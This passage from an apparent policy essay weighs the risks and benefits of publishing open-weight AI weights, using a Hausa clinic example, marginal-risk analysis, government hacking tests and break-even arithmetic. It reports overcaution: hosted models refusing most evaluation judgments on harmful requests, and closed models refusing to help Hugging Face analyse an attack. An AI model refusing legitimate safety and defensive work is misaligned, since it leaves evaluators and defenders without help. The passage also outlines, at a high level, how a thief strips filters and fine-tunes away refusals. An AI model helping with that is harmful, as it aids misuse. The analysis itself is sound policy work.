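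Some of the expertise already exists. Azime and colleagues recruited three native-speaking annotators and a coordinator for each of their ten languages. Most had training in linguistics, translation or education. After a round of review, all three Hausa annotators agreed in 99% of cases on whether a request was safe. Most of these cases were clear, however, and judging a dangerous medical answer would also require a clinician.

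Evaluators who rely on hosted models may also find that the models do not complete the work. When Azime and colleagues used such models to judge answers to harmful requests in African languages, Claude Fable 5 refused or failed to complete 71% of the judgments, Gemini 3.8 Flash 36%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.1%. The team has since built a small program that a ministry could run without asking any provider. It recognises refusals in African languages with an F1 score above 90, compared with less than 70 for an earlier multilingual program.

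If each clinic asks 100 questions a day, the 200 clinics will receive about 600,000 answers a month. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would make 600 of them dangerous, and reviewers would have to read about 3,000 random answers to be fairly sure of finding a dangerous one. Staff would have to collect the records on a drive, so a fault could continue for weeks before anyone noticed it. Nurses therefore need a way to report a bad answer immediately, by phone if there is a signal.

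Fixing the fault would also be slow. OpenAI replaced its faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the ministry would have to carry a corrected file to 200 clinics. The ministry could phone the clinics first and tell them to stop using the model, if it had given someone the authority to decide this.

### The ministry's copy after each step

The table follows the ministry's copy from download to clinic, assuming that the developer supplied a filter and a watermark but no hardware lock:

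| Step | Still protects patients or helps investigators | Weaker or missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download | Refusals, mainly in English; the filter; the licence; the watermark | The provider's monitoring and account checks |
| Adapt to Hausa | The licence; the filter, if it works in Hausa | Refusals and the watermark |
| Install offline | The remaining refusals; the filter; clinicians' review | Automatic corrections and remote monitoring |

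The ministry can make up for many of the losses. It can add refusals in Hausa, adjust the filter, and retest both on the compressed version the clinics will use. It can also appoint staff to review the model's answers and give nurses a number to call. All these measures depend on the ministry wanting them to work.

### The same copy in a thief's hands

Now suppose that someone copies the model from a clinic's computer. They begin with the same refusals, filter, licence and watermark as the ministry, and can get past most of them:

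1. They run the model without the filter, which takes no technical skill.
2. They fine-tune away the refusals, which takes minutes on a rented processor. This may weaken the watermark too.
3. They run the model offline, where no provider or platform can see what they do.

If a model is stolen, its licence still applies, but it may be unclear whom to sue. The ministry's evaluators and nurses have no influence over what the thief does. If the developer filtered the training data, the stolen copy still lacks whatever the filtering kept it from learning. A hardware lock might have stopped someone who took only the file, but so might disk encryption, which comes free with most operating systems. Neither would stop a staff member with the password and a working machine.

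The thief gains little that was not already public, since anyone can download the original model. The main additions are the model's fluency in Hausa and any patient records on the computer, so the ministry should keep those records encrypted and delete them once reviewers finish with them.

Safeguards can protect people who choose to use them with a transferred model far better than they can stop people who want to avoid them. A filter that catches nine out of ten harmful requests in a clinic catches none when someone runs the model without it. A developer who cites this catch rate as evidence that a release is safe has shown only that it is safer for people who keep the filter on. With a limited budget, the ministry would protect its patients better by paying for tests in Hausa and people to review answers than by buying locked hardware.

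## The argument against release, premise by premise

A published model's safeguards mostly protect people who choose to keep them. The argument against publishing the weights of a strong model builds on this:

1. Anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply.
2. The stripped model gives malicious users materially more than they already have.
3. Withholding the model would keep that capability from them.
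4. The expected harm exceeds the benefits that people would lose.
5. Safer routes can supply most of those benefits.

Premise 1 holds for refusals, which cost less than $200 to remove even from a 70-billion-weight model. It is weaker for a model whose developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. Premise 5 is not necessary, because a large enough expected harm would justify withholding a model even if nothing could replace it. But without a safer route, the argument depends much more on premise 4. How well the premises hold varies by model, so the argument may succeed against only some releases.

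### What a release adds to existing dangers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the extra danger of deliberate misuse that open weights create, beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia has no marginal risk on that score, however alarming its answers look. The framework has six steps, applied here to an imagined ransom attack on a district hospital:

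| Step | The hospital example |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the threat | A small criminal group uses a stripped model to break into the network and lock patients' records |
| Existing risk | Criminals already attack hospitals with stolen passwords and ordinary hacking tools |
| Existing defences | Backups, software updates and, in richer hospitals, security staff |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Tests of how far open-weight models get without expert help, compared with older tools |
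| Ease of new defences | The hospital could use the same model to find its own flaws, if someone there can run it and fix them |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Test networks are simpler than real ones, and investigators may not learn which model an attacker used |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open weights had made society less safe, but they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

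They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at this with open models and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims and many such models could run on a phone. The framework can therefore count against release, as it did for these images on the basis of documented harm.

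The evidence on hacking has changed a lot since then. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. K3 completed the whole attack once. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone first gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is little evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-run bank.

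### Which baseline to use

The same release can look harmless or dangerous depending on which models it is compared with. The two governments also tested models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. The leading American closed models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 therefore added eight points to what was openly available, but it did not exceed what closed models could already do.

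The open baseline is usually better for judging misuse. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on, so a criminal cannot count on getting a model that scores 76%. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get past their filters too. The fairest baseline is the best open-weight model plus whatever attackers can extract from hosted ones.

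Moonshot seems to have a looser standard. When it announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). If that frontier includes closed models, the rule would let Moonshot publish a model as good at hacking as the best of them, without their filters or monitoring.

The baseline also rises as more models are released. On Moonshot's exploit test, K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already public, so on that measure it added nothing. But it scored 47.7 points above K3, whose weights were released about three months earlier. A developer could report both comparisons, one with the best model available today and one with what was public on a fixed date. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used only the first. Wallace and colleagues explain that they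 emphasized added harm more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts marginal risk as a useful measure but holds that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, partly because users keep fine-tuning the model and building better software around it. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, attributes much of the danger to that software, which can let a model run code and act on its own. With better software, a model that could not carry out an attack in July may be able to do so in December, even if its weights have not changed.

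Premise 2 now holds for hacking by people with modest skills, at least for releases that improve on the best open-weight model. The evidence comes from tests rather than known attacks, and Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### The evidence in biology

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies are too old to show what current models can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

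That finding concerns the best models, most of which are closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, the best open and closed models came within five points of human experts' estimated score on practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Stronger open-weight models have come out since, and some probably exceed that score.

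It is much less clear that good answers let someone make a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practice, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier. But a model that explains why an experiment failed meets some of the need for practice, and does so better than a search engine.

The larger difference between hacking and biology is how quickly defences can arrive. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the correction to every user. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He treats this as an open question for testing to resolve. If he is right, a small marginal risk in biology matters more than a large one in hacking, because society has less chance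 to recover.

### How long withholding a model would delay an attacker

Premise 3 fails if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla report that they accounted for seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues more generally that restricting one supplier may only determine who gets a capability easily and who has to look for it.

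*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It pairs each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

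The range of four to seven months rests on two open-weight models, and AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it used few networks. It also cautioned that its July figures did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. Soon afterwards, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built nearly as many working exploits in Anthropic's tests as Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models behind that jump, which had appeared about five months earlier.

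Closed models have since improved. On 2 December Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027.

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. That is a good reason for OpenAI not to publish GPT-6.2 Astra now. For a developer with a weaker model, the relevant delay is the time until somebody else publishes an equally strong one, which is much shorter:

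- Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June. About six weeks later Moonshot published the weights of K3, which did better on both government tests.
- Within two months of that, DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash, which did far better than K3 on Moonshot's exploit test.

If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have had to wait only about six weeks for a better model. That delay could still have helped a hospital that used it to install updates.

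Each of those companies could have pointed to the others as a reason to publish. If all three had waited, the delay would have been longer, so premise 3 is much stronger when applied to a rule that binds every leading developer than to one company's decision. Kapoor and colleagues list this coordination problem among those their framework cannot solve.

Closed developers also help their competitors catch up, even while keeping their weights secret, because competitors can train models on the answers they get through a closed model's API. This method, called distillation, takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei says that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

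### A break-even calculation

Kapoor and colleagues leave out the benefits of release and the cost of withholding a model, so premise 4 needs a separate calculation. Let B be the benefit of publishing a model, H the cost of a disaster, and p the probability that someone uses the model to cause it. If no other model could do either, release breaks even when:

p = B ÷ H

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is $2 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion. The break-even probability, p, is then 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. Publishing the model is worthwhile only if the actual probability is lower.

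Other models change both sides. Let b be the share of the benefit that people would get from them anyway, and h the share of the harm:

p = (1 − b)B ÷ (1 − h)H

If other models would supply 90% of the benefit but only 50% of the harm, release adds $0.2 billion in benefits and puts $250 billion at stake. The break-even probability falls to 0.08%. Half of that risk would exist anyway, so release can add at most 0.04 percentage points to the risk before it does more harm than good.

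| Benefit available anyway | Harm possible anyway | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.4% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% |

The common argument that somebody else will publish a similar model does not change the break-even point if that model would replace the same share of the benefits as of the harms. The argument favours release only if that model would replace a larger share of the harms than of the benefits.

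A new frontier model probably resembles the second row. Most pupils, farmers and nurses would do nearly as well with last year's model, but the new abilities may be the ones an attacker lacked. A model adapted to Chichewa is the opposite case. Suppose its benefit is only $20 million, other models would supply 10% of that, and 99.9% of any harm would be possible without it. The break-even probability is then $18 million ÷ $500 million, or 3.6%, although the benefit is a hundredth as large.

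The result also depends on how much the disaster costs. NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. With that figure and no substitutes, the break-even probability is 20%. But because cyberattacks can happen many times, it makes more sense to count them than to ask whether one occurs. A thousand extra ransom attacks at $2 million each would cancel the whole $2 billion benefit, even if none of them looked like a catastrophe.

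The same method can be used to evaluate a delay. If the $2 billion arrives evenly over two years, waiting a month costs about $83 million. A month of further testing is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the $500 billion disaster by at least 0.017 percentage points, or one in 6,000.

Nobody can measure probabilities this small. If each release carried a 0.4% risk, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through about 750 releases without a catastrophe. At 0.08%, the same would be true of about 3,700 releases. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore cannot show that the risk is below either threshold.

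With so much uncertainty, the decision depends heavily on who has to provide the evidence. Özcan and colleagues put that burden on developers. This seems right for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because proof of harm would come only once the pandemic had begun. For a small translation model, the same rule would block a clear benefit because of a remote risk.

### Who would bear the harm

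A total in dollars does not show who gains and who loses. People in a country with weak defences could get much of the benefit of open weights and also suffer much of the harm.

Hacking is the clearer case. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 cost the same, the ten attempts it needs for one success at its measured rate would cost $460. A criminal might spend $460 to attack a small hospital that wasn't worth 20 hours of an expert's time. K3 succeeded against the kind of network that has no security staff, unlike a multinational bank's. The organisations newly at risk are those with little money to steal and little protection, and many of them are in poorer countries.

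The same organisations are the least able to use open-weight models for defence. Finding a flaw does not help a ministry that has nobody to repair it, or whose supplier no longer updates the software. Early access to Mythos Preview helped a small group of trusted organisations prepare but left out almost everyone else. AISI's preparation time is therefore shorter in practice for a clinic in Malawi than for a company in that group.

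A pandemic would harm every country, but unequally. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries. A country that cannot make or buy vaccines quickly has more reason to fear biological misuse of a model, whoever published it.

Whether giving more weight to poorer people favours release depends on who benefits and who is harmed. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If the benefits go to poorer people and the harm falls on richer ones, this assumption raises the 0.08% threshold to about 0.8%. If both fall on poorer people, the threshold stays at 0.08%. If a company in California gets most of the benefit while hospitals in poorer countries bear the losses from the attacks, the threshold drops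 to 0.008%.

The people who would bear the harm rarely have a say in the release. A developer that publishes weights as aid could at least ask governments and hospitals in the recipient countries what they expect to gain and whether they could cope with more attacks. They might prefer an older model plus money for cybersecurity.

### Safer routes to the same benefits

Three alternatives could supply some of what a strong open-weight model offers:

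| Need | Hosted access | Shared computing | Smaller open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top performance on hard tasks | Yes | Only if a developer supplies a strong model | No |
| Adaptation to a local language | If the provider sells fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Use without internet | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy | The provider can read requests | The centre's operators can read requests | Yes, on the user's own machine |
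| Protection from a foreign cut-off | No | If the centre holds the weights | Yes |

Hosted access is the best substitute for open weights when someone needs a very capable model and has an internet connection. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes people it serves badly. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident who needs help planning a protest overnight. Her requests to a hosted model would go to a company that may have to answer her government's demands for data. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

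Gladstein's case is good, and analyses that count only economic benefits omit it. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. A dissident without a powerful computer would have to rent one and trust its owner. An authoritarian government can also download the same weights for surveillance and run them on far more computers.

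A shared regional centre could run a strong model for many universities without letting each of them download it. This resembles hosted access with a different host. A developer might agree to this for a model it would never publish, but if the weights leaked from the centre even once, the effect would be the same as publication. The centre would also protect users from a foreign company, but it would give their requests to the governments that run it.

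Smaller models are the most useful alternative for the main uses cited in the aid argument. A 12-billion-weight model can answer questions in Chichewa on a gaming graphics card, and smaller models in the same family usually contain less information about dangerous biology. Small models will not stay harmless forever, though, because each generation fits more ability into the same hardware.

Premise 5 therefore holds for translation, lessons and many health questions, but not for a dissident who needs a strong private agent, or a bank that wants to search its own code for flaws without sending it abroad. Withholding a frontier model does deprive poorer countries of some benefits, but these are much smaller than the total benefits of AI to those countries.

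### The dispute of July 2026

K3's performance started a public argument about whether the US government should restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, an industry letter coordinated by Microsoft urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, but Anthropic did not.

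Microsoft's letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Its main answer is that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. It adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which could break or be attacked in ways outsiders cannot detect. It also asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared training data and tests.

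In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems, which supports the point about defenders. But this is one case, and closed developers could fix the problem by giving verified defenders wider access. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that companies' positions tend to follow their business models. Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from models that only they can sell. OpenAI's signature is a partial exception to this pattern.

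Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and pointed out that criminals are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses a ban would bind. He asked instead for three measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- acting against industrial-scale distillation
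- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release

The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Chip controls may not do much to limit open weights either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit China's computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, helped by more efficient algorithms.

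Mandatory testing is most relevant to the argument against release because it would replace guesses about premise 2 with measurements. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, which would spare most teams that adapt small models to local languages. He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global and include China.

Both sides oppose a ban and want targeted measures against illegitimate distillation, so they are closer than the publicity suggested. They differ mainly over when to act on evidence of danger. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants release to depend on tests done before anyone can download the weights. A government can watch for ordinary fraud and respond to it, but Amodei's position is stronger when a release cannot be reversed and the harm might kill millions.

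An article in Tech Policy Press, which doesn't share Anthropic's commercial interest, reaches a similar view. It argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that companies should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not they publish its weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answers a different objection. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and could end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The article replies that a mix of open and closed models creates more value and spreads defensive tools. If Ball is right about investment, some people who fear rapid progress would count the lower investment as a benefit of release.

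UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats the question as one of proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious groups could obtain AI, and then to assess whether existing arms-control arrangements could help. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) presents a November study from that project, which examines the growing risk from armed and criminal groups outside any state and why policy has not kept up. The comparison with weapons fits the concern about who gets a capability, but it fits the remedies less well, because inspectors who can count missiles and trace uranium cannot count copies of a file.

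### Bans and export controls

A government that wanted to restrict open weights would have to decide what to prohibit. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty. As Amodei says, a ban on use by domestic businesses would miss criminals. A ban on publication would stop American developers but not Moonshot. A ban on downloading would require a government to monitor what its citizens store on their computers.

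Export controls normally require a licence to send something to a foreign buyer, but publishing weights sends them to everyone at once, with no buyer to check. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that controls would force developers to verify each customer's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Verification is difficult even for hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that after the order of 12 June, Anthropic switched off its two models worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Khawam thinks controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints.

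The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious American attempt to control weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May before it took effect. The rule exempted all published weights, so it would not have stopped any open release even in full force. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. A critic in From the New World opposed the rule but praised the exemption for published weights, because adapting AI for poorer countries requires models that are cheap, available and easy to customise.

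The rule's exemption for weaker closed models applied the idea of marginal risk crudely, since controlling a model makes little sense when a better one is free to download. The rule's weakness was that it also exempted open weights, so a developer needed a licence to send its best weights to one company in Kenya but not to publish them to the whole world. According to a later assessment in Just Security, export controls may still gain time, particularly those on chipmaking equipment, but they can no longer determine who leads in AI when open releases spread advances so widely.

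Hedlin would rather have the United States compete by building safer open-weight models. He argues that if it left the field, Chinese models would keep spreading anyway, including some with weaker safeguards. It would also find it harder to negotiate common standards with Beijing, because it would have no comparable models of its own to restrict. He proposes three ways to pay for the effort:

- an advance market commitment, in which the government promises tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models meet set standards of performance and safety
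- a preference for secure American open-weight models in government purchasing, where agencies need to customise or host them
- a market in distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers can pay to train on the best closed models' answers

Advance commitments have worked for poorer countries before. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met those countries' needs. Whether Hedlin's version would work depends on its safety standards, because nobody has yet built refusals that an attacker cannot remove. A government could instead pay for things developers can deliver now, such as well-tested data filtering, worst-case tests with the refusals removed, and refusals that still work after a team in Kano has fine-tuned the model in Hausa.
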